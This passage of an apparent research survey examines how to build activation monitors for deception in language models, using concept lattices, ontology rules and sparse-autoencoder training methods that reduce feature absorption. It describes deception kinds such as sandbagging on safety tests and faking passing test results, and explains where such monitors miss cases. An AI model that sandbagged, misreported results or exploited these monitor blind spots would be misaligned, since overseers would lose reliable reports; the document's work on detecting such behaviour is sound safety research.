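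Zhang, Lin and colleagues also prove a limit on joint firing for any ReLU SAE. In a finite set of inputs, a group of latents firing together can pick out a concept exactly only if no input outside the concept lies in the convex hull of the concept's instances. The earlier example of two kinds of deception with activations $a$ and $-a$ fails this condition, because honest responses have activation zero, which is halfway between them.

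This is the only direct application of concept lattices to SAE latents that I have found. Its experiments use artificial clusters, photographs of ten kinds of object, and sentences from reviews with star ratings. Nobody seems to have built a lattice of latents for deception.

### Noisy activations and incomplete tables

Closure is fragile because it uses only the attributes that every object in a set shares. The latent in the last row of the table of firing patterns also fires on honest errors. It shares no attributes with anything, so the closure becomes the whole table. If the objects were individual responses, a single false alarm or miss could have the same effect.

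One remedy is to use kinds of response as objects and mark a kind as detected if the latent fires on a large enough share of its instances. The result then depends on the cut-off. For example, a latent might fire on 80% of misleading omissions, 60% of misleading truths, 45% of fabrications and almost nothing else. With a cut-off of 70%, it looks like a good latent for misleading omissions. With a cut-off of 50%, the closure adds fabrication. With a cut-off of 40%, the latent covers all of deception and there is no hole. A developer should therefore try several cut-offs and keep the original percentages. Grandien and colleagues avoid a strict yes-or-no order between latents by measuring how often a parent latent is active when its child is.

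A plain yes-or-no table also hides soft absorption. For data with more than two values, Ganter and Stumme use conceptual scaling, which turns each measurement into several yes-or-no attributes. For a latent, these could be "fires" and "fires at more than half its usual strength". An input on which the latent fires at a fifth of its usual strength would have only the first attribute, so the table would show the weakening.

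Scaling has proved useful on real records. Ganter and Stumme describe a system for Frankfurt Airport that covered 18,389 departures in one month, with 110 recorded attributes and 77 scales. By combining the scales for aircraft positions and baggage conveyors, analysts found four aircraft at Terminal 2 whose conveyors were at Terminal 1, a combination that nobody had programmed the system to treat as an error.

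A more basic problem is that somebody has to choose the attributes and decide which objects have them. Ganter and Stumme stress that a lattice can be only as correct and complete as its table. They also point out that there is no "set of all chairs" in the mathematical sense, because whether something is a chair is partly a matter of interpretation. Whether a model intends to cause a false belief (column I) is also partly a matter of interpretation, and two people who disagree about it will disagree about which responses count as deception.

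The lattice does offer some help in finding missing rows, because we can read implications from it. An implication holds if every object with certain attributes also has certain others. Four of them determine the whole deception lattice:

- I implies K: whoever intends a false belief knows the truth.
- W implies K: whoever withholds information knows the truth.
- K and F together imply I: whoever knowingly states a falsehood intends a false belief.
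- F and W never occur together.

In attribute exploration, an expert reviews such implications and either accepts each one or supplies a counterexample. Counterexamples are easy to find here. A model playing a character in a story may state a known falsehood without intending anyone to believe it. Adding this case to the table creates a ninth concept, with intent {K, F}. A model could also invent a passing test and leave out a failed one, which combines F with W. Someone with mistaken beliefs could intend to deceive without knowing the truth. A developer could use each counterexample as a new test case for the monitor.

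### Can we recover such tables from language models?

Two papers have tried to derive lattices from language models, but neither used SAE latents. In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) used BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words. They filled in one blank in sentences such as "The ... is an animal that can ..." and recorded the probability BERT gave each candidate for the other. They took the average or maximum of these probabilities over three phrasings to fill a table of objects and attributes, then applied a threshold to turn each entry into a yes or no.

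They tested the tables against three reference sets: 165 regions with 45 official languages, 354 animals with 25 behaviours, and 122 diseases with 33 symptoms. One measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The best score on this measure was 0.84 for regions and languages but only about 0.21 for animals and behaviours. For deciding which concepts an object belonged to, the best F1 scores were 0.71 for regions, 0.65 for animals and 0.61 for diseases. The ordinary BERT models failed on diseases, and the 0.61 came from a version trained on biomedical text.

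The recovered lattice contained concepts nobody had named in advance, such as regions where people speak both German and French. This is an advantage over a fixed list of categories. But the method uses the model's predictions about words, so it doesn't show how the activations represent a concept or which SAE latents would detect it.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, moved from predictions to internal vectors. The hypothesis is that attributes correspond to directions with thresholds, and that these together encode a concept lattice. If $v_g$ is the vector for object $g$, $d_m$ the direction for attribute $m$ and $\tau_m$ its threshold, then the degree to which the object has the attribute is

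$$\sigma\big(\alpha\,(v_g \cdot d_m - \tau_m)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply it rises near the threshold. Each attribute detector is in effect a supervised probe. A concept with several attributes corresponds to the region where all its probes exceed their thresholds.

Xiong tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, with concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. GPT-4o chose the attributes and filled in the reference table. For each attribute, Xiong computed the direction that best separated concepts with it from concepts without it. He then compared the attributes of pairs of concepts to predict which concept was a kind of the other. The F1 scores below, in percent, give the range over the three models:

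| Domain | Concepts | Attributes | F1 for attributes | F1 for "is a kind of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82–83 | 72–77 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82–83 | 57–71 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 78–80 | 62–76 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 70–72 | 62–68 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 74–75 | 61–70 |

Random directions scored about 45–50% on attributes, and a simpler method based on averages scored 50–68%. For the "is a kind of" relation, the full method beat the simpler one in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and domain, all except Mistral on plants.

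These scores are the main evidence for the hypothesis. The paper also proves that thresholded directions form a complete lattice, but this is weak evidence because every yes-or-no table, even one filled in at random, has a concept lattice. To support the hypothesis, the lattice has to match the relations we care about.

The results on meets and joins are less convincing. The meet of "horse" and "zebra" should contain only things that are both, yet the top-ranked terms include "pony", "stallion" and "foal". The scoring formula may be partly responsible. A meet must have the attributes of both concepts, which suggests taking the larger of their two scores for each attribute, but the formula takes the smaller.

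Probes for separate attributes can recover some of the order between concepts, which is encouraging for a deception monitor. A developer could try the same with probes for K, I, F and W. But scores were lower for the abstract domains, events and cognition, than for animals, and deception is also abstract. Larger Llama models, up to 70 billion parameters, improved most on the abstract domains. The objects were also all single concepts such as "German shepherd", and recognising an intention in a whole response may be much harder.

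### Training with a lattice, and how large it gets

Lattices can also guide training. In *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) used them to train image classifiers that predict readable attributes, such as hooves or stripes, before naming the class. They built a lattice with the classes as objects, then trained an earlier part of the network on attributes from a more general level of the lattice and the last part on attributes from a more specific level.

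The lattice-guided network reached 91.9% accuracy on 100 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, compared with 88.3% for an ordinary classifier of this type. On CIFAR100 it reached 79.5%, but a variant that put all the attribute layers at the end reached 82.4%. On a dataset of 50 animal classes, one of the existing methods was slightly better than the lattice-guided network.

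A two-level hierarchy written by GPT-4 gave about the same accuracy as the lattice on all three datasets. The lattice-based network depended more on its attributes. Turning off 1% of them at random cut its accuracy on the ImageNet classes to 60.6%, compared with 89.2% for the GPT-4 version. Vemuri and colleagues take the GPT-4 version's smaller drop as a sign that it was using information that bypassed its stated attributes. But losing so much accuracy from a few missing attributes could also make the lattice-based network a fragile monitor. The method also needs attribute labels for every class, so it doesn't help discover unknown kinds.

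The same work illustrates how quickly lattices grow. In the worst case, the number of concepts is 2 raised to the number of objects or the number of attributes, whichever is smaller. Real tables stay far below this limit, but their lattices can still be too large for a person to read:

| Dataset | Classes | Attributes | Share of table filled | Formal concepts | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
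| Animals with Attributes 2 | 50 | 85 | 36.8% | 64,315 | 37 seconds |
| ImageNet100 | 100 | 700 | 2.6% | 1,593 | 5 seconds |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 700 | 2.3% | 915 | 2 seconds |

The smallest table has by far the largest lattice because so much of it is filled. Tables for deception are likely to be dense too, since attributes such as knowing the truth apply to most kinds of deception. The small table above is 55% full. If a developer described the 16 types of deception from the earlier probe study with ten attributes, the lattice could have up to 1,024 concepts, which a program could handle but would be too many to inspect by eye.

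An iceberg lattice reduces the number of concepts by keeping only those with large extents. This is risky for a safety monitor because the discarded concepts have the fewest examples, and a rare kind of deception could be among them.

The closure test doesn't require building the lattice. To test one latent, a program finds the attributes shared by the kinds on which it fires, then finds every kind that has those attributes. This takes two passes through the table, however many concepts the full lattice contains.

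## What do taxonomy and ontology research require of a concept hierarchy?

So far, a child concept has been related to its parent by implication, meaning that every instance of the child is an instance of the parent. But a developer listing kinds of deception will probably start from everyday phrases such as "a bluff is a deception", and phrases of the form "an X is a Y" can also express other relations. Researchers who build taxonomies (classifications from general to specific) and ontologies (formal descriptions of the things and relations in a subject) have worked on this ambiguity for decades.

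### What "is a" can mean

In *What is-a is and isn't* (1983), the computer scientist Ronald Brachman catalogued the uses of "is-a" links in semantic networks, which are diagrams of concepts joined by labelled links. He proposed splitting the "is-a" link into its separate meanings. Burgun and Bodenreider list several of these meanings in *Aspects of the Taxonomic Relation in the Biomedical Domain* (2001), including subset, specialisation, conceptual containment, and the relation between a set and its prototype.

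The differences between these relations matter for deception. "A fabrication is a deception" can be part of a definition, under which nothing counts as a fabrication unless the model means to deceive. "The false statements in this dataset are deceptions" means only that one set contains another, which may not be true in another dataset. "Deception is saying something false" describes a typical case and leaves out misleading omissions.

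Medical vocabularies contain similar confusions. Burgun and Bodenreider studied the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines about 800,000 concepts from more than fifty families of vocabularies. The UMLS treats "hip dislocation" as a synonym of "acquired hip dislocation", the most common form, and so lists congenital dislocation as a kind of acquired dislocation. It also lists Addison's disease as an autoimmune disease, which is true of many cases but not all. A program that follows the links would wrongly conclude that Addison's disease caused by tuberculosis is autoimmune.

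Whether sandbagging is a kind of deception also depends on the definition. If sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, it is often but not always deceptive. For example, a model that plays chess badly because the user asked for an easy game deceives nobody. If sandbagging means underperforming so that evaluators underestimate the model, every case is deception, because the definition includes the intention to cause a false belief.

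Either definition can work, but they imply different tests. Under the broad definition, a deception monitor should not flag the easy chess game, and a tester who counted the game as a miss would understate the monitor's recall. Under the narrow definition, any case of sandbagging that the monitor doesn't flag is a miss.

In *I Lied About the Trees, Or, Defaults and Definitions in Knowledge Representation*, Brachman (1985) argues against relying on default properties that particular cases can cancel. Defaults make it easy to represent exceptions like three-legged elephants but impossible to build composite concepts whose meaning depends on their parts. If "deceptive" were only a default property of sandbagging, we could not conclude that a case of "sandbagging on a safety test" was deceptive.

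### When is a subclass link legitimate?

Guarino and Welty (2004), in *An Overview of OntoClean*, describe a method for checking subclass links. They count one concept as a subclass of another only if all its instances belong to the other in *every possible* state of affairs. The modeller first describes each concept in terms of three notions:

- **Rigidity.** A concept is rigid if none of its instances could stop being one, as with "human". It is anti-rigid if all of them could, as with "student".
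- **Identity.** A criterion of identity determines when two instances are the same one.
- **Unity.** A criterion of unity determines which parts make up one whole. An ocean is a whole, but an amount of water can be scattered anywhere. A concept has anti-unity if none of its instances has to be a whole.

Four rules then restrict which links are allowed:

| If the parent | then the child must | A link that breaks the rule |
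|---|---|---|
| is anti-rigid | be anti-rigid | Every human is a student |
| has a criterion of identity | have the same criterion | Every time interval is a duration |
| has a criterion of unity | have the same criterion | Every amount of water is an ocean |
| has anti-unity | have anti-unity | Every ocean is an amount of water |

In the second example, an interval has a duration but is not itself a duration. An hour on Tuesday and an hour on Wednesday are two intervals but only one duration, so if intervals were durations, they would be both two things and one thing.

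Guarino and Welty stress that the modeller chooses the descriptions and the method shows what follows from them. The rules therefore don't determine what deception is. Applying them to deception shows that a developer must first decide what its instances are.

If the instances are pieces of text, "deceptive" is anti-rigid, because "All tests passed" is a lie after a failed run and honest after a successful one. "Deceptive" therefore can't be the parent of a rigid concept such as "text that contains the words 'all tests passed'", even if every such text in a dataset happens to be a lie. If the instances are instead acts, each consisting of a model producing a text with a certain aim, deception can be rigid, because an act with a different aim would arguably be a different act. A dataset that labels texts without their circumstances doesn't contain the information needed to label acts.

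Identity and unity affect how to count cases. If a model misleads a user over twenty messages, some of them true, that is one deception made up of twenty messages, so the deception isn't a kind of message. Guarino and Welty make the same point with a bridge club and a poker club, which are two clubs even if they have the same members. Activation monitors usually score single tokens, but a misleading omission is a property of a whole response, so a developer has to decide how to combine the token scores before counting misses.

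Another common mistake is to use a subclass link to mean that members of one class can belong to another. Guarino and Welty found "animal" listed under "agent", although the modeller meant only that animals *can* be agents. Listing "withholding information" under "deception" is the same mistake, since a model that openly refuses to reveal a password withholds information without deceiving anyone.

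A criticism in *Towards a Consistent Logical Framework for Ontological Analysis* limits how far these rules apply to data. The paper points out that an anti-rigid concept can contain a rigid one in fact, though not by necessity. For example, all humans might happen to be students. Records of which latents fire together also show only what happened. If the text used to test an SAE contained no open sandbagging, a latent for sandbagging might fire only when a latent for deception did. To find out whether the link holds more generally, a researcher would have to add cases such as the easy chess game.

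### Overlapping kinds and leftover cases

A set of subclasses is disjoint if no instance belongs to two of them, and exhaustive if every instance of the parent belongs to at least one. For a parent $p$ with children $c_1, \dots, c_n$, these conditions are

$$\text{disjoint: } \neg(c_i \land c_j) \ \text{ for } i \ne j \qquad\qquad \text{exhaustive: } p \Rightarrow c_1 \lor \dots \lor c_n$$

The subclass relation goes the other way, from each child $c_i$ to the parent $p$. A monitor that reads a single "deception" latent relies on that latent firing for every child concept. A monitor that flags an input when any detector for a specific kind of deception fires relies on those kinds covering every case of deception.

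Some designers of taxonomies require siblings to be disjoint. Burgun and Bodenreider argue that this is too strict for a field as broad as medicine. A neuroendocrine cell is both a nerve cell and an endocrine cell, and pulmonary tuberculosis is both a lung disease and an infectious disease. Boundaries can also be arbitrary. The maximum width of a papule, a small raised spot on the skin, is 1 cm in one reference work and half a centimetre in another.

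Current medical vocabularies allow such overlaps. According to *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure*, a term in the network behind the International Classification of Diseases can have more than one parent. SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for health records, also allows this.

Kinds of deception overlap too, partly because lists of them mix different dimensions. In the 16 types that Natarajan and colleagues used for their probes, "white lies" refers to a lie's motive or seriousness, "dishonesty under pressure" to the circumstances, and "forgery" to a method. A forgery made under pressure belongs to two types. A developer should therefore label each response yes or no for each kind. If annotators had to choose only one kind, a test could count a correct detection of another as an error.

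According to Dorrell, sparsity favours SAE latents for mutually exclusive categories, so training tends to impose the disjointness that Burgun and Bodenreider found too strict.

A missing category can also cause errors in existing categories. Vascular dementia has both mental and physical features, but UMLS had a type for mental disease and none for physical disease. Under its rules, the only way to allow for the physical features was to file vascular dementia under the general type "disease", so it was missing from the mental diseases. Similarly, if a labelling scheme had a category for fabrications but none for omissions, annotators might label a response that contained both as "deception". The response would then not count towards recall on fabrications.

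Many medical coding systems put whatever fits no specific class into a residual class, such as "other diseases of the lung". Burgun and Bodenreider object that such a class has no definition of its own. It contains whatever its sibling classes leave out, so it changes whenever someone adds a sibling.

Absorption turns a parent latent into a residual class, as it did with the "animal" latent. If a wider SAE added a latent for cats that absorbed the parent, the "animal" latent would stop firing on cats, although its decoder direction and label might not change. A developer who switched to a wider SAE could therefore lose recall on a kind of deception that the old latent caught.

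### Turning the requirements into tests

Grandien and colleagues turned ideas like these into measurements for SAEs. They ask for latents that people can interpret, children that are more specific than their parents, and siblings that resemble each other. They also set four requirements for how latents behave on individual inputs. Let $a_p$ and $a_c$ be the activities of a parent latent and a child latent, and let $C(p)$ be the set of the parent's children.

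**Activation implication** requires the parent to fire whenever the child does. The score is the share of the child's inputs on which it does:

$$s_{ai} = P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$$

**Activation dominance** requires the parent to fire at least as strongly as the child when both are active:

$$s_{ad} = P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)$$

**Frequent refinement** requires an active parent to be accompanied by at least one active child in many cases:

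$$s_{rf} = P\big(\text{some } c \in C(p) \text{ has } a_c > 0 \mid a_p > 0\big)$$

**Conditional correlation** requires the parent to fire more strongly when its children do. The score is a rank correlation $\rho$ (1 if the two always rise together, −1 if one always falls as the other rises), calculated over the inputs on which at least one child is active:

$$s_{cc} = \rho\Big(a_p,\ \max_{c \in C(p)} a_c\Big)$$

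The first score detects ordinary absorption. For animals and dogs, it is 1 in the faithful dictionary and 0 in the absorbing one.

Dominance and correlation can detect soft absorption. A parent latent that still fires, but much more weakly than its child, satisfies activation implication but not activation dominance. If the parent's activation also falls as its children's activations rise, the correlation between them is negative.

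Low scores don't always indicate a fault. Refinement in the faithful dictionary is only 0.2, because dogs are a fifth of the animals and no other animal has a latent. A child can also legitimately fire more strongly than its parent. Grandien and colleagues give the example of an egg image, where the model's confidence may be higher that the image shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. They therefore expect dominance to hold only on average.

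### What the tests found

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE on image representations from three models: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and Gemma-4 E2B, which handles both text and images. The six types were a standard Top-K SAE, two Matryoshka SAEs (one with nested sparsity levels and one with nested dictionary sizes), an SAE with separately penalised groups of latents (EWG-SAE), one that encodes an image step by step (MP-SAE), and one with a built-in hierarchy (H-SAE). Each had about 6,100 latents, with 64 active at a time.

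Only the H-SAE comes with an explicit hierarchy. For the others, the researchers linked a parent to a child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's total activity. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build these graphs and another 500,000 to test them. They also removed very small groups, latents with too many children, and redundant links. These are the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs:

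| SAE type | Latents in the graph | Parents with children | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE (built-in hierarchy) | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

The MP-SAE had no links. Most of the other hierarchies had only two levels, and only the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels had a substantial number of latents below the second. Even in that SAE, the latents differed clearly in specificity only between the first two levels. About 1,700 of its latents, mostly at the lower levels, fired on many of the same images as a sibling. Some may be near-duplicates, in which case the graph contains fewer distinct concepts than its size suggests.

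The standard Top-K SAE grouped latents sensibly, with children more specific than their parents and similar to each other. But its parents and children fired with inconsistent strengths, and an active parent seldom had an active child. The Matryoshka SAEs did better on how latents fired together, though soft absorption remained. The average correlation was positive for every SAE with a graph, but each also had many parents that fired more weakly as their children fired more strongly.

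The H-SAE's design makes parent and child latents fire together, and they did so consistently. But even with this imposed structure, almost none of the children scored as more specific than their parents. For example, one parent latent responded to images of the environment and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to that theme.

The specificity score is only a proxy. It measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, so an incoherent latent looks "abstract". Grandien and colleagues attribute the H-SAE's result mainly to incoherent children. The proxy does work on a known hierarchy, since 94% of children scored as more specific than their parents when they applied it to the classes of ImageNet, a labelled collection of photographs.

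The way the researchers extracted the graphs is a more serious problem for anyone who builds monitors. The 90% threshold nearly guarantees high activation implication, and it excludes the worst cases of absorption. In the absorbing dictionary, the "animal" and "dog" latents never fire together, so the graph wouldn't link them and none of the four scores would reflect the absorption. When the researchers built the graphs from similarity between latents instead, activation implication was much lower, but the main differences between SAE types remained.

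The links also need not mean "is a kind of". Grandien and colleagues deliberately allow looser relations, such as the one between a tennis racket and tennis. One of their graphs groups angels with birds and places eggs under chickens. An egg isn't a kind of chicken, but a picture of an egg may well suggest a chicken. For the same reason, high activation implication between sandbagging and deception wouldn't show whether one is a kind of the other or merely accompanies it.

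All these results come from images. Nobody has yet shown that the same SAE designs would behave this way on deception in text.

### What can people fix in advance?

Grandien and colleagues suggest fixing the upper levels of a hierarchy and letting training discover the lower ones. UMLS has a similar structure, with 134 general types above its 800,000 concepts. Burgun and Bodenreider consider this a simple way to classify a huge vocabulary, but the general types don't always determine how two specific concepts are related. When researchers tried to infer these relations from the types, a third of cases were ambiguous because, for example, a chemical can either cause a disease or treat it.

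People can decide what counts as an instance of deception, which attributes define the broad category, and which links are true by definition, without placing every kind of deception in the hierarchy by hand. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* explains that in SNOMED CT, people state some relationships and a program infers others from the concepts' definitions. A developer could similarly define deception as knowing the truth and intending to cause a false belief, describe sandbagging by its attributes, and let a program work out whether sandbagging falls under deception.

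Researchers have to discover from the activations how a particular model divides up these cases, because they can't work it out from a definition. In the CLIP graphs, one latent for "pool" had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables beneath it, apparently because English uses the same word for some of them. Researchers also have to use the activations to find any latents that absorb part of the broad concept.

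How a model represents a category shouldn't change what the monitor is meant to catch, though. If a model represented white lies separately from other lies, the developer would still have to decide whether the monitor should flag white lies and, if so, add a detector for them.

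## Which changes to training reduce absorption?

An SAE's training loss favors absorption, so a developer can try to change the loss. Several recent methods do this without specifying which latents are parents of which others. Some raise the loss when a general latent fails to activate, and others raise it when a specific latent copies the general latent's direction.

### Nested dictionaries

The best-known of these methods is the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and set several cut-off points. The latents before each cut-off have to rebuild the activation without any help from the later ones. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

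$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of cut-offs, the last of which includes the whole dictionary. The term $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is a standard addition that revives latents which never fire.

In the example of animals ($p$) and dogs ($p+c$), suppose the first level contains only the parent latent, which writes $p$, and the second level contains both latents. If the parent latent doesn't fire on a dog, the first level reconstructs nothing and its error is $\|p+c\|^2 = 2$. If the parent latent fires at 1, the error is $\|c\|^2 = 1$. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the first level's error on every dog. It still lowers the sparsity penalty, which the toy experiments apply at each level. Over the two levels, the activities on a dog add up to $1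 + 2 = 3$ in the faithful dictionary and $0 + \sqrt{2}$ in the absorbing one, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ absorption reduces the penalty by only 0.16. Once the parent latent fires, only $c$ is left for the second latent to write.

The nested loss is less effective against soft absorption. If the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$ on dogs, the first level's error rises by $\delta^2$, while the sparsity saving grows in proportion to $\delta$, so a small shortfall still lowers the total loss. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the parent latent would fire about 5% more weakly on dogs than on other animals. The sparsity penalty can't be the only cause, since Grandien and colleagues found soft absorption in Matryoshka SAEs that fix the number of active latents, and Chanin and colleagues saw it in a toy top-k SAE.

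The protection also depends on a cut-off falling between the parent and child latents. If both belong to the same group, every reconstruction includes both or neither, so training favors absorption as much as it does in an ordinary SAE. Early groups tend to hold common, general features. Deception is general but probably rare in ordinary text, so its latent could end up in a late group with the latents for its subtypes.

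For the main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and the full width. At an L0 of 40, their absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for batch top-k SAEs. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, and the batch top-k SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, at 70% compared with 72% for the batch top-k SAE.

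On 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, code and news, a classifier that used only the most relevant latent also did better with Matryoshka SAEs than with batch top-k SAEs at every L0. Bussmann and colleagues ran two tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts. In one, they trained a classifier on data in which profession and gender went together, then turned off the latents for gender to see whether it could still identify the profession. In the other, they turned off the latents for one class and checked whether only that class's classifier got worse. Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than six other designs on both tests.

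In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and one for female names that still fired on "Lily".

The method increased training time by about half. It also had no clear advantage on models trained only on chess or Othello games, where researchers know the features to look for, and did slightly worse there at a high L0.

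### Hedging

The early levels of a Matryoshka SAE are in effect small SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. *Feature Hedging* uses this term for what happens when an SAE has too few latents to represent correlated features separately and a latent mixes in parts of them.

The first level of the example shows why. Suppose its only latent fires at strength 1 on every animal and writes $p + tc$. The error is $t^2$ on an animal that is not a dog and $(1-t)^2$ on a dog. Dogs are a fifth of all animals, so the average error per animal is

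$$0.8\,t^2 + 0.2\,(1-t)^2$$

The error is lowest at $t = 0.2$, the child's share of the parent's cases. At this value the latent writes the average animal, $p + 0.2c$, which lowers the error from 0.20 to 0.16. If the latent can also fire more strongly on dogs, the best value of $t$ rises to about 0.24. Training on the same frequencies gave a $t$ of about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because dogs are always animals, so adding $c$ to the encoder doesn't make the latent fire on any more inputs.

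This tilt does not hurt a monitor's recall, since the "animal" latent now responds more strongly to dogs. Hedging can cause problems when two features are correlated but neither implies the other. In a second toy experiment, feature B was present in 20% of the cases where feature A was present and in 10% of the rest. With a weak sparsity penalty, the single latent mixed the two, so a monitor using it to detect A would also respond partly to B. When the researchers reversed the two frequencies, the latent took on a *negative* component of B, and a stronger penalty did not remove it. If deception were rarer in technical writing, for example, a hedging "deception" latent would read lower on technical text and could miss deception there. This could happen without absorption, because no other latent would have to carry the missing direction.

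To measure hedging in language models, the researchers trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the new latents. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should shift along the new latent's direction. Absorption changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder, so it can't explain this shift. In one case, adding a latent for style sheets in web pages removed that latent's direction from an older latent for "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and other files.

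The researchers found hedging at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, after subtracting the shift expected from random directions. Hedging was by far the worst at 4,096 latents and below, a range that includes the first level of Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs.

Their remedy is to give each level its own weight $\beta_m$ in the loss. In the example, let the first level have weight $\beta$ and the whole dictionary weight 1, and let the parent latent fire at 1. On other animals, the unwanted $tc$ stays in both reconstructions. On dogs, the child latent supplies whatever is missing from the second. The best tilt is then

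$$t = \frac{0.2\,\beta}{\beta + 0.8}$$

which is 0.11 for equal weights and 0.05 for $\beta = 0.25$. At $\beta = 0$ the tilt disappears, but so does the protection against absorption. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly.

For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used five levels and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step from the largest level to the smallest. With a multiplier of about 0.75, which gives the smallest level a weight of 0.32, the SAE did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on probing, splitting and one of the two concept-separation tests, and absorption stayed low. Higher multipliers did better on the other separation test, which uses professions and gender, and the researchers could not explain why. They don't expect one set of weights to suit every latent, because the right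 balance depends on how often each child occurs.

### Penalties on overlapping latents

Absorption leaves a trace in the decoder. In the absorbing dictionary, the parent and mixed latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71, while in the faithful one it is zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add a penalty on such overlap to a batch top-k SAE. For each latent, the method finds the most similar other latent and squares their cosine similarity, then averages over the dictionary:

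$$\mathcal{L}_{orth} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(\max_{j \ne i}\ \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes. In the two-latent example, this is 0.5 for the absorbing dictionary and 0 for the faithful one. Comparing all pairs of 65,536 latents would be slow, so the method compares latents only within random groups of 8,192, which it redraws at each step.

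These are the results for layer 20 of two models at an L0 of 70:

| SAE | Gemma-2-2B: absorption | Gemma-2-2B: variance explained | Llama-3-8B: absorption | Llama-3-8B: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 37.1% | 78.4% | 49.0% | 70.4% |
| Batch top-k | 22.0% | 84.3% | 14.8% | 76.9% |
| Matryoshka | 1.5% | 81.1% | 2.2% | 72.2% |
| OrtSAE | 9.5% | 83.6% | 7.0% | 76.2% |

OrtSAE removed about half of the absorption and lowered explained variance by less than one percentage point. Matryoshka SAEs removed nearly all of it but lowered explained variance by three to five points.

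It is unclear why the penalty works as well as it does on spelling. Chanin and colleagues found that absorbing latents typically have a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the letter's direction, so the squared similarity is typically at most about 0.02. An absorbing latent's nearest neighbour may also be an unrelated latent. Another weakness is that the penalty on a pair doesn't depend on how often the pair fires, although absorption saves more when the child is common.

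Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, respond to that weakness by bringing in the latents' activity across a whole batch of inputs. (The name stands for cross-sample consistency regularization.) Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activities over the batch, $j(i)$ the latent most similar to it, and $\rho_i$ their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative. The added penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\big)$$

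Take a batch with 20 other animals, 5 dogs and 75 inputs without an animal. As before, the ordinary sum of activities is lower for the absorbing dictionary. The sum of the two lengths $\|Z\|_2$ reverses the order:

$$\text{faithful: } \sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} \approx 7.24 \qquad\qquad \text{absorbing: } \sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} \approx 7.63$$

The factor $\rho^2$ then multiplies these by 0 and 0.5, so the penalty for the faithful dictionary is zero. Without this factor, the penalty would also push unrelated latents to merge.

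Jin and colleagues describe their method as having a theoretical guarantee, but the guarantee is conditional because the sum of lengths rises with absorption only above a threshold. In the example, the sum is lowest, at 7.07, when the child latent has taken over a third of the parent's direction, so minimizing the sum alone would encourage mild absorption. Only the factor $\rho^2$ counteracts this. In trained SAEs, 88.1% of the absorbing pairs were above their threshold, and most of the rest were mild cases.

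The table gives the absorption rates that Jin and colleagues measured at an L0 of 100. The Gemma figures are averages over five training runs and come from layer 12, while the others come from layer 20.

| SAE | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch top-k | 19.1% | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| Batch top-k with C²R | 6.6% | 4.1% | 0.2% |

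C²R had less absorption than OrtSAE on all three models, although their confidence intervals overlap on Gemma. Matryoshka SAEs still had the least absorption on Gemma and Llama. On Qwen, the unmodified SAE had so little absorption that we can learn almost nothing from the comparison.

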